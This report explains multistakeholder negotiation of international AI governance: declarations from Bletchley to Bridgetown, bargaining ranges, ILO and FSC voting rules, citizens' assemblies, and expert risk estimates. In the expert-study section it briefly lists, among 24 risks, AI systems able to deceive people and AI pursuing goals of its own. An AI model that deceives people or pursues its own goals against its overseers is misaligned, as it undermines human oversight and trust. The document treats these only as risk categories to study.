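# Negotiating shared AI governance among governments, companies, researchers and civil society

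## What the parties are trying to agree, and where talks stand

Since 2023, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups have been negotiating how to govern artificial intelligence. Most of the talks concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The parties want a common diagnosis, which is a statement that all the main parties accept of what the risks are, how likely and severe they are, and what is still in dispute. They also want a joint ethical framework, a set of principles they all accept, even if for different reasons.

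A diagnosis also has to cover urgency, meaning how much the parties lose by waiting. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies, so a rule about publishing dangerous models loses much of its value if it comes a month late. A larger risk may be less urgent if it builds slowly and leaves years to prepare.

A diagnosis of AI's risks and a framework for governing AI can each exist without the other, and February 2026 produced examples of both. Early that month, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report. It reviewed the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause but made no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). Later that month, 88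 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding agreement on principles of inclusive, human-centric AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A government can endorse those principles without taking a view on how likely a catastrophe is.

The United States endorsed the declaration but not the report. Bengio said US officials had commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version, according to TIME magazine, as relayed by the blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026). The US had backed the first report a year earlier, and its reasons for the change are unclear. Bengio called the refusal largely symbolic. That is fair with regard to the report's findings, whose validity depends on the evidence. But the report is not a diagnosis shared by all the main parties,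 because the country with the most frontier developers did not accept it.

### Who the parties are

Governments can pass laws, control access to their markets, and spend public money. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, as a condition of market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Organisers of a UN meeting in July 2026 collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building (help for countries to develop and run AI themselves), while most other groups put safety first. Governments' own priorities differed at the meeting, where the US delegate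 stressed adoption and economic growth and the European Union's delegate warned of a race to the bottom.

If talks fail, a large government can legislate at home or form its own international group. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Small states have much weaker options. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to make it a condition of sale that buyers can cut off a model in an emergency, but a country that small has little leverage over a seller beyond refusing to buy.

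Companies hold the models and most of the evidence about them, so they mainly offer the other parties access. At Bletchley Park in 2023, ten AI developers and cloud providers met ten governments and the European Union to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China took part in the wider summit but is not on the session's list of participants. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

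The companies do not share a single position. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). If talks fail, companies in both camps can keep building under rules they write for themselves, but a firm that sells in many countries may have to satisfy many separate laws.

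Researchers offer assessments that the other groups might believe. They want better evidence to work from, and many want governments to act on it. Their influence depends on their credibility, so some avoid recommending policy. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI declined to do so, arguing that it would politicise the panel's evidence. Researchers can still publish and issue warnings outside the talks. In September 2025, some 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a call for governments to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI. Researchers overlap with the companies, though, since many of the leading experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them.

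Civil society includes campaign groups, charities, unions and professional bodies. They want protection for the people they speak for, know about the harms those people face, and claim to represent people whom no other party represents. Their campaigns sometimes succeed. According to the campaigners' own account, the 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, states and UN agencies launched a coalition on children and AI after a joint campaign led by the children's rights group. If talks fail, civil society groups can campaign, sue or publish ratings of the companies. They cannot withhold AI models or market access, so their strongest leverage is refusing to endorse an agreement. The wider public also has a stake but no delegation of its own, and depends on governments and civil society to represent it.

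### Multilateral and multi-stakeholder processes

In a multilateral process only governments decide, though they may consult others, whereas in a multi-stakeholder process other groups help write the text and sometimes help decide on it. Diplomats use the term "multi-stakeholder" loosely. The official statement from the Paris summit (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) uses the phrase "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive" for the summit's approach, but its signatories were governments.

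Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how such processes worked in practice up to mid-2025. He found that companies and civil society take part, which can make the line between them and governments seem blurred, but that states still make the decisive choices about the agenda, the text and its implementation. A summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 fits his description. More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The summit's main call, addressed to the UN's member states, was for a multilateral framework.

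Who attends matters less than who can change the draft's wording and whose objection can block its adoption. Governments can argue that they should keep both powers because they answer to whole populations and the UN gives each of them a seat. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 meeting had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The opposing argument is that governments acting alone may write rules for systems they cannot inspect.

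### What a deal has to beat

Negotiators judge an offer against the best they could do if talks failed, known as their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its own BATNA, and if there are no such deals, even a skilful chair will not bring the parties to agreement.

Suppose a government and a company are negotiating how many days outside testers get with a new model before its release. Each day of delay costs the company $2 million. Without a deal, the company expects a law that would cost it $80 million per release, so it gains from any deal under 40 days. The government thinks testers need at least 15 days to find anything it could not learn after release, and would prefer no deal to a shorter test. Both sides could therefore accept a test of between 15 and 40 days. If the government also needs the support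 of a civil society coalition that would campaign against any deal for fewer than 30 days, the range shrinks to between 30 and 40.

Then the bill fails in parliament. The company now expects to lose only $20 million without a deal, so it will accept no more than 10 days. That leaves no range for agreement, even though nobody has become less reasonable.

A change of belief can bring it back. Say the company comes to think that each untested release carries a 5% chance of an accident costing it $1 billion, and that outside testing would prevent the accident. That is an expected loss of $50 million. Its cost of having no deal rises to $70 million, its limit to 35 days, and a deal of 30 to 35 days suits everyone again. This is the practical reason to work on a common diagnosis before haggling over duties: what a party believes about the risk helps to set what it will pay to reduce it. (It can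 cut the other way. A party that learns the risk is smaller than it feared will pay less.)

The figures are invented, but they measure something real. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release.

Parties' alternatives to an agreement also help explain who walks away. By the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A country in that position can build frontier AI with or without a global agreement, so it loses little in the short run by refusing to sign one. Refusing may still be unwise, because an accident or an attack could cross borders regardless of what the United States or China has signed.

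### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

- November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- May 2024: Governments adopted the Seoul Declaration at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted together.
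- September 2024: UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, the mandate for the UN's later work on AI governance, according to the United Nations (2026).
- February 2025: About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement and the United States and the United Kingdom declined, according to Weights & Biases' *US and UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at Paris Summit*.
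- 5 February 2026: About a third of the countries at a military AI summit in Spain agreed a declaration on AI in warfare, with the United States and China staying out, as Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported.
- 21 February 2026: The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.
- June 2026: G7 leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with AI executives over a working lunch at Évian, in France.
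- 6–7 July 2026: The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a forum for all 193 member states that was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.
- September 2026: American technology executives accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, the White House Accord, at a meeting with President Trump.
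- November 2026: Macron announced that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call.
- 23 November 2026: At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year.

Guterres wants this framework to include all countries, rest on shared principles and have independent oversight. He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. He also said that countries need a shared understanding of emerging risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

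At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But no one yet has the job of delivering an agreement. A Secretary-General can ask for negotiations but cannot order them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and when he spoke the UN had not chosen a successor. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, halfway through the year he set. Experts at a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues already doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues.

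### How to judge a process

Four tests apply to any of these efforts, and a process can pass one while failing the next.

Whether the necessary parties have joined depends on whether the text can work without those who are absent, and the number of signatures is a poor guide to that. For example, a declaration on military AI that neither the United States nor China accepts places no new limits on the largest AI powers.

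The New Delhi text got the signatures that the military declaration lacked, but it contained no concrete commitments, as noted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The lack of commitments probably helped it get those signatures, because a text that requires little is easy to sign. The Bletchley signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each of them to decide whether acting is appropriate. One way to test such a text is to ask what a particular signatory would have to do differently after signing, and how anyone would know if it had not.

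Whether behaviour changed is the hardest thing to establish, because a party might have acted the same way anyway. Written commitments have multiplied, and 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, according to TIME. But in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns on the issue, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, a promise to pause matters most when the threshold is close, and the companies made these changes as capabilities were growing.

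Any agreed text needs a way to be revised, but only with the agreement of the parties who relied on it. The UN panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow between three and eight times during the single year Guterres allowed for drafting, and a framework written around today's models would be out of date by the time it was finished. The four companies' pause commitments could be revised, but each company could change its own without the others' agreement.

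## Deciding who takes part and how votes are counted

Before drafting starts, a convener has to decide which groups to admit, who chooses their representatives, whether those representatives make decisions or only advise, and what counts as agreement. Participants fight over these choices because they are hard to reopen.

Companies have a strong claim to take part in AI talks because they hold the models and can obstruct an agreement they dislike. People affected by the results also have a claim, but they usually cannot block a deal, so a convener who considers only bargaining power will leave them out. But admitting everyone can make agreement harder, because each additional group with a veto can narrow the range of deals that all sides would accept.

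Choosing the representatives is just as difficult. A government that chooses civil society's delegates may choose friendly ones, and if the groups choose their own, the best-funded organisations tend to win. As Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN's Global Dialogue lowers the stakes by negotiating nothing. It is easy to admit participants when none of them can block anything.

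### One country, four votes

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, has let employers and workers vote on treaties for more than a century. Under its constitution, ILO (1919), each member country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to the annual conference, who each vote individually. Governments must nominate the employer and the worker in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. A government gains no advantage by sending only one of the two, because that delegate may speak but not vote.

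Adopting a convention (a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it) takes two thirds of the votes cast. Suppose 100 countries each send two government delegates, one employer and one worker, and all 400 delegates vote. If all 100 employers vote no, the other 75% of delegates can still adopt the text. To block it, employers need 34 more votes, which 17 governments could supply. Governments hold half the votes, so together they can block any convention, but they need support from employers or workers to adopt one.

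An easier way to block a measure is to abstain. At the International Labour Conference, a vote is invalid if the votes for and against add up to less than half the delegates entitled to vote, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference Guide* (2025). In June 2005 the conference voted 288 to 8 for a convention on work in fishing, but the convention failed because the total was one short of the quorum of 297. One more vote, even one against, would have let it pass. Employers from rich and poor countries had abstained, along with the governments of China, India, Japan and the United States, according to ICSF's *A lost opportunity* (2005), an account by a support group for small-scale fishers. Two years later the conference adopted a fishing convention by 437 votes to 2, according to ITF's *ILO Fisheries vote ‘a victory for embattled crews’* (2007).

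In the committees that write the texts, by contrast, the three groups have equal weight and a simple majority decides (Boockmann 2000, *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*). So employers hold a third of the votes when a committee drafts a text and a quarter when the conference adopts it.

### What the ILO did about automated management

The ILO recently used this system for platform work, which includes ride-hailing, food delivery and online tasks. Software often assigns this work, influences pay and shuts off workers' accounts.

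In 2025 the delegates voted by 1,480 to 1,064 to write a binding convention, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*. These are presumably weighted committee votes, because a conference of 187 countries cannot have more than 748 delegates. The 58% majority was enough in a committee but would have failed in the final vote. Employers also got something from that round. Their group welcomed the move towards a convention of principles without excessive detail, according to the World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025).

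On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193, with 406 delegates voting for it, 8 voting against and 36 abstaining. The governments of China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted for it, those of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). The US delegate objected to imposing detailed, binding rules on fast-changing parts of the economy.

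States that ratify Convention No. 193 must make platforms tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work, and for a review when a platform withholds money, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both procedures. The convention never mentions artificial intelligence, but it covers automated systems that use it, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*.

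The way delegates reached these clauses complicates the ILO's reputation as a model of open negotiation. De Stefano (2026) reports in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the articles on responsible use of automated systems, on explanations and reviews, and on unlawful deactivation came out of closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons. These two groups had the most directly opposed interests, and each could bring votes to whatever they agreed. Governments, which hold half the votes in the full conference, had fewer chances to put their views on record. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side and so had a close but not neutral view of the talks.

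Both sides made concessions to reach the compromise. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* (MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, 2026), written for a law firm that advises employers, calls the automated-management clauses "very heavily contested", partly because they arguably went beyond the ILO's mandate. Bot Populi, by contrast, objects that platforms need not disclose the objectives built into their systems or the categories of data they use. Several transparency provisions in the draft Recommendation, the non-binding guidance meant to accompany the convention, were not included in the final convention. According to ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026), a trade union body, the conference then ran out of time to finish the Recommendation and asked the ILO's Governing Body to take it up in November.

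The near-unanimous vote is also a poor guide to how many workers the convention will protect, because a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Using records up to 1999, Boockmann estimated that a country had about a one-in-four chance of ratifying a given ILO convention within 25 years of its adoption.

### Three chambers, each with a veto

Members of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certifying forests and timber, join an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Governments have no chamber of their own. Each chamber has a third of the voting power, divided equally between members from the global North and South, regardless of how many members each group has.

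FSC members first try to reach consensus, which the FSC defines as the absence of sustained opposition. If they vote, more than half of each chamber's voting power must be present in person or by proxy, and a motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of the voting power overall, according to the FSC's *Voting*.

Recruiting more companies does not let a timber company outvote environmental groups, and those groups cannot impose a cost that most of the economic chamber rejects. Half a chamber, which holds a sixth of the total voting power, can also block a motion. If every Southern member of the social chamber votes no, the yes vote there cannot exceed 50%, and the motion fails. At the ILO, opponents need more than a third of the votes cast to block a motion.

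The FSC has produced principles for forest management and a certification scheme that covers more than 150 million hectares, though evaluators disagree about how much it has affected forests. Even with the FSC's vetoes, Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the scheme did not protect forests consistently.

Members also keep arguing about the categories. The FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists one motion for the 2025 assembly to adjust the voting percentages of individuals and organisations, and another to create a fourth, Indigenous chamber. If the four chambers had equal votes, each existing chamber's share would fall from a third to a quarter, and the new chamber would also have a veto.

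### The same preferences, opposite results

Suppose 100 countries are negotiating an AI agreement. They send 200 government delegates, 100 company delegates and 100 civil society delegates, who take the place of the worker delegates at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Under the ILO's rule, all 400 vote in one pool. Under the Forest Stewardship Council's rule, each of the three groups is a chamber with a third of the voting power. The example assumes that everybody votes and that delegates from the North and South split the same way.

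The delegates vote on two proposals. One would make companies let outsiders test their models before release. The other would limit governments' access to the data that AI companies hold about their users.

| | Mandatory outside testing | Limits on government access to data |
|---|---|---|
| Governments in favour | 180 of 200 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Companies in favour | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
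| Civil society in favour | 95 of 100 (95%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| ILO rule | 305 of 400, or 76%: adopted | 260 of 400, or 65%: rejected |
| FSC rule | 72% overall, but only 30% of companies: rejected | 68% overall and a majority in every chamber: adopted |

Mandatory testing passes under the ILO's rule because the companies' no votes are only 70 of the 400 in the pool. Under the FSC's rule, it reaches two thirds overall but fails in the company chamber. The limit on data access fails under the ILO's rule and passes under the FSC's, because governments have half the votes in the ILO's pool but only a third in the FSC's system.

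A convener who already knows how the parties would vote can come close to choosing the result by choosing the voting rule. This is a particular problem for AI talks because many of the parties' positions are already public. Each party will therefore judge a proposed rule by how it affects its own chances of winning the vote.

### Six categories in the drafting, none in the final vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, between 2005 and 2010. It balanced stakeholder groups during drafting but left the final decision to its members, which are national standards bodies. The working group had six stakeholder categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category for researchers, consultants and others. Each national body could nominate up to six experts, one for each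 category, and about 450 experts took part.

The participants worked by consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. A well-organised category of participants could therefore delay a clause for a long time. The unions had further protection because the ILO had its own agreement with ISO to keep the standard consistent with international labour conventions.

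Only the national standards bodies voted on the final text, though, and a stakeholder category that was still unhappy could not veto it. Sixty-six bodies voted in favour, 11 abstained and five voted against, including those of the United States and India. ISO had decided at the outset that the standard would be guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it. That probably made agreement easier, since no company risked failing an audit over a clause it had let through.

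### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, avoids counting votes. People take part as individuals, and the chair of a working group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus", sometimes after asking people to hum for or against a proposal. Pete Resnick, an engineer, wrote in a 2014 note on the practice that the chair should ask whether the group has dealt with each objection, not how many people hold it. A design with a hundred supporters can fail if five people have found a flaw that nobody has addressed.

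In the Internet Engineering Task Force, a participant can in theory hold up a standard by raising a valid objection, but not just by refusing to agree. The chair has a lot of power, though participants can appeal if they think the chair has misjudged the group's views. The task force has produced the standards behind e-mail and web traffic this way. It helps that engineers can test a protocol by checking whether two machines can use it to communicate, but they have no similar test for whether an ethical principle is right.

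In April 2014 Brazil tried the method on a political text when it hosted NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo on the principles of internet governance, with participants from 97 countries. Governments, companies, civil society, and technical and academic experts each had a microphone for their group, and the chairs called on the groups in turn. Committees with members from all the groups then revised the draft.

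After two days the meeting adopted a statement by rough consensus. Russia and Cuba objected and India reserved its position. Under usual UN practice, those objections could have blocked the text. Many civil society participants were also disappointed, because they found the wording on mass surveillance weak and because the drafters had moved net neutrality (the equal treatment of internet traffic) to a list of topics for later discussion.

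The objectors probably let the statement go ahead because it had no legal force. A government can put up with a chair overruling it on a declaration. If the text were a treaty, that government would not sign, and the chair's finding of rough consensus would not bind it.

### The closed room at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, reduced civil society's role while negotiating its convention on AI. Civil society groups had joined the negotiating committee as observers, without votes. In January 2023 the committee handed the drafting to a group open only to potential parties to the treaty, meaning states and the European Union. The news outlet Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still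 comment when drafts came back to the full committee.

Negotiating in private makes some sense, because delegates who can't suggest a concession privately may never suggest it at all. Employers and workers at the ILO also did their hardest bargaining in private, but the workers had their own negotiator in the room, while civil society had no one in the Council of Europe's drafting group.

One of the main disputes was whether the treaty should place the same obligations on companies as on public authorities, as civil society groups wanted. The convention the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 applies its obligations to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply those obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. A government can therefore join without applying the convention's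 obligations to most companies that build AI.

Closing the drafting group to observers may have contributed to the weak clause, though nobody can show how much. The order of events fits, and the United States, which reportedly asked for the closed group, also opposed binding companies in the same way as public bodies. But the observers never had a vote, so governments that wanted a weak clause could have insisted on it in front of them. The campaigners did lose an early look at each draft and the chance to embarrass a government while the wording was still open.

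### Who is still missing

A seat in the negotiations is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford to send someone. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. Few charities could afford even a small share of that. The spending does not buy votes directly, but it pays for people to read every draft and propose replacement wording, which matters most in detailed drafting such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

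Even people inside the industry recognise that cost, time zones and location are among the things that keep smaller organisations out. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom were at Google at the time of writing, list these barriers in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025).

Poor countries face the same problem. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. The UN's Global Dialogue is meant to include those countries, but it received no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions. Camelli and de Mooij also warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages give them political influence.

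The fishing vote of 2005 shows how that can happen. In ICSF's account, several developing-country governments abstained because they had no particular view and gave in to the employers' arguments. ICSF wanted the convention and was angry about losing it, so its account may be unfair to those governments. Still, a delegation with nobody to study a long technical text has to rely on someone else's reading of it. Weighted votes like the FSC's protect the Southern members who take part, but do not give them the staff to study such texts.

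People who belong to no organisation are even harder to include. The ILO's worker delegates come from the most representative unions, and many platform workers have no union. Dawn cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 million and 435 million app-based workers. Holding an election among them would be hard without a more precise count, and the people whose lives AI will affect are a much larger and less clearly defined group.

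### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is one way to give people without an organisation a chance to take part. The organisers choose members by lot, so no lobby can pick them, and adjust the selection so that it resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. The members then have time to hear evidence before they make recommendations.

The best-known success is Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, which spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question backed allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. Thirteen months later, 66% of voters approved removing the constitutional ban. The two questions differed and a long campaign separated the votes, but the assembly had shown politicians that the public might accept broader access to abortion than they had assumed. Its recommendations also had a route to a decision, since parliament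 took them up and the constitution required a referendum.

France's climate convention had a weaker connection to the people in power. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members "without filter", then rejected some, and the government diluted others. In 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

Smaller exercises of this kind have dealt with AI. In 2023, Meta ran a forum on AI chatbots with Stanford University, with participants from four countries. Meta was both the sponsor and one of the companies under discussion, and it remained free to ignore the answers. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly selected people for their views on AI in the European Union.

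A global assembly is possible on a small scale. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to deliberate on climate change, and the members presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit. Governments at the summit had no duty to respond. A hundred people also cannot precisely represent eight billion, and whoever runs an assembly still chooses the question and the experts, so a determined sponsor could do much to steer it.

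An assembly also cannot replace a party to the negotiation, because its members control no models or markets and cannot promise that anybody else will comply. They are better placed to advise on value judgments, such as how much risk the public should bear for faster medical progress, than to settle the details of a testing procedure. Their advice can influence an agreement only if the assembly reports while the text is still open and the negotiators promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing. An assembly that meets for five weekends would fit easily into the year that Guterres has proposed for a global framework.

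## Finding out where the parties disagree about risk

Two delegations can both call AI dangerous and still want opposite clauses in an agreement. One may expect powerful systems in three years and the other in thirty. They may expect the same systems but disagree about whether those systems would do harm. Or they may agree about the harm but each want the other to pay for preventing it. A convener who doesn't find out where they disagree can spend months gathering evidence on a point nobody disputes.

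### Five sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a "catastrophe" | No, but the parties can agree on wording |
| Forecasts of capability | When AI will be able to do most office work | Yes, though perhaps too late to be useful |
| Beliefs about what causes harm | Whether developers could repair a dangerous failure after it happened | Partly, through research and experience of smaller failures |
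| Values | How much growth to give up for protection against a rare disaster | No, the parties have to bargain or find wording that each can accept |
| Interests | A rule that protects everyone but costs one company money | No, but changing who pays can |

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses a similar scheme, sorting the premises of arguments about AI into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. It has no category for interests, because it studies the reasons people give in public, and few people offer their own profit as a reason. A negotiator has to add that category. A company that would lose money from a testing rule will usually argue that the tests don't work, and may sincerely believe it. A negotiator can check whether money is behind the objection by asking whether the company would drop it if somebody else paid for the tests.

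Two people could give dates decades apart for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and still expect the same future, because they define the term differently. AGI usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, but specific definitions vary. In a 2025 survey, the researcher Severin Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and tested forecasters, requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An AI that surpassed the best scientists at research but managed hotel bookings poorly would meet Field's definition but not the institute's.

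A definition can also imply a legal conclusion. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) insisted that AI is a designed artefact and usually a product, so its makers owe due diligence and face liability. Bryson also dismissed the idea that AI itself is an existential threat. Someone who fears such a threat could still accept the claim about products and liability, so a drafter would do well to put the two claims in separate sentences.

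### When acting now pays

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion and that a safety measure costs $5 billion. The measure is worth its cost if

cut in the probability of catastrophe × loss > cost.

A party that expects the measure to cut the probability by 1 percentage point values it at $10 billion and acts, while a party that expects a cut of 0.1 points values it at $1 billion and waits. The measure breaks even at a cut of 0.5 points. Each party is acting sensibly given its own estimate, so calling one alarmist or the other reckless will not help.

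It is useful to ask how a party arrived at 0.1. The cut in risk is the product of three estimates: the chance that a dangerous capability arrives within, say, five years, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, and the share of those catastrophes that the measure would prevent. In this invented example, three parties reach the same low figure in different ways.

| | Capability arrives | Catastrophe follows | Share prevented | Cut in probability |
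|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 50% | 4% | 50% | 1 point |
| Party B | 5% | 4% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| Party C | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| Party D | 50% | 4% | 5% | 0.1 points |

Party B doubts that the capability is coming. Party C expects it but thinks it will do little harm. Party D is as worried as Party A but thinks the measure is useless. Impressive test results from a new model might persuade B, but they wouldn't change C's or D's position. D might vote for a stricter measure, but a convener who groups B, C and D together as sceptics won't find that out.

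A party's values affect how large it judges the loss to be. A party that expects action to cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points will still act if it puts the loss above $5 trillion, perhaps because, unlike the others, it counts harm to future generations.

Parties that agree about a risk can still disagree about a measure because they bear different shares of its cost and of the potential loss. For example, a company might accept all of A's estimates but have to pay the whole $5 billion and suffer only 2% of the loss, or $20 billion. The measure would be worth $200 million to that company, so it would refuse. More research into the risk would not change its decision, but a law that made it liable for more of the damage could, and so could a government that paid part of the cost.

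This formula compares acting now with never acting, but the parties could also act later. Urgency depends on what a delay would cost. If A could wait a year and still get a cut of 0.8 points, waiting would cost it $2 billion in expected losses. It should wait only if it expects to save more than that, for example by learning how to design a cheaper measure. If the parties agree about what evidence would change their minds but not about whether that evidence will appear, a conditional commitment may suit them better than more argument.

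### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for estimates of this kind. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participating experts completed all three.

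The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

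Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, and centralisation of power was at 18.0%.

With mitigations, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. The centralisation of power was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%. The figure for competitive racing between developers fell further than most, from 16.6% to 7%. The experts may think racing is comparatively easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues point out that high figures also have more room to fall. The researchers described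 the mitigations in a single sentence, so different experts probably imagined different policies.

These numbers are alarming, and a negotiator who quotes them should first read the definition of catastrophe. A harm qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so it would meet the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused that much damage every year.

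The thresholds are also far from equal, as Saeri and colleagues concede. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to $13,000 billion, or 130 times the financial threshold. In the act-now calculation for dangerous capabilities, mitigations cut the experts' probability by about 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 billion if the catastrophe only just meets the financial threshold, and $1,300 billion if it kills a million people. This 130-fold difference within a single definition is much larger than the tenfold gap between Party A and Party B.

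A stricter definition produces much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give the overall chance of a disaster, because one disaster could count under several headings. The experts did not estimate that overall chance.

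#### Who the experts were

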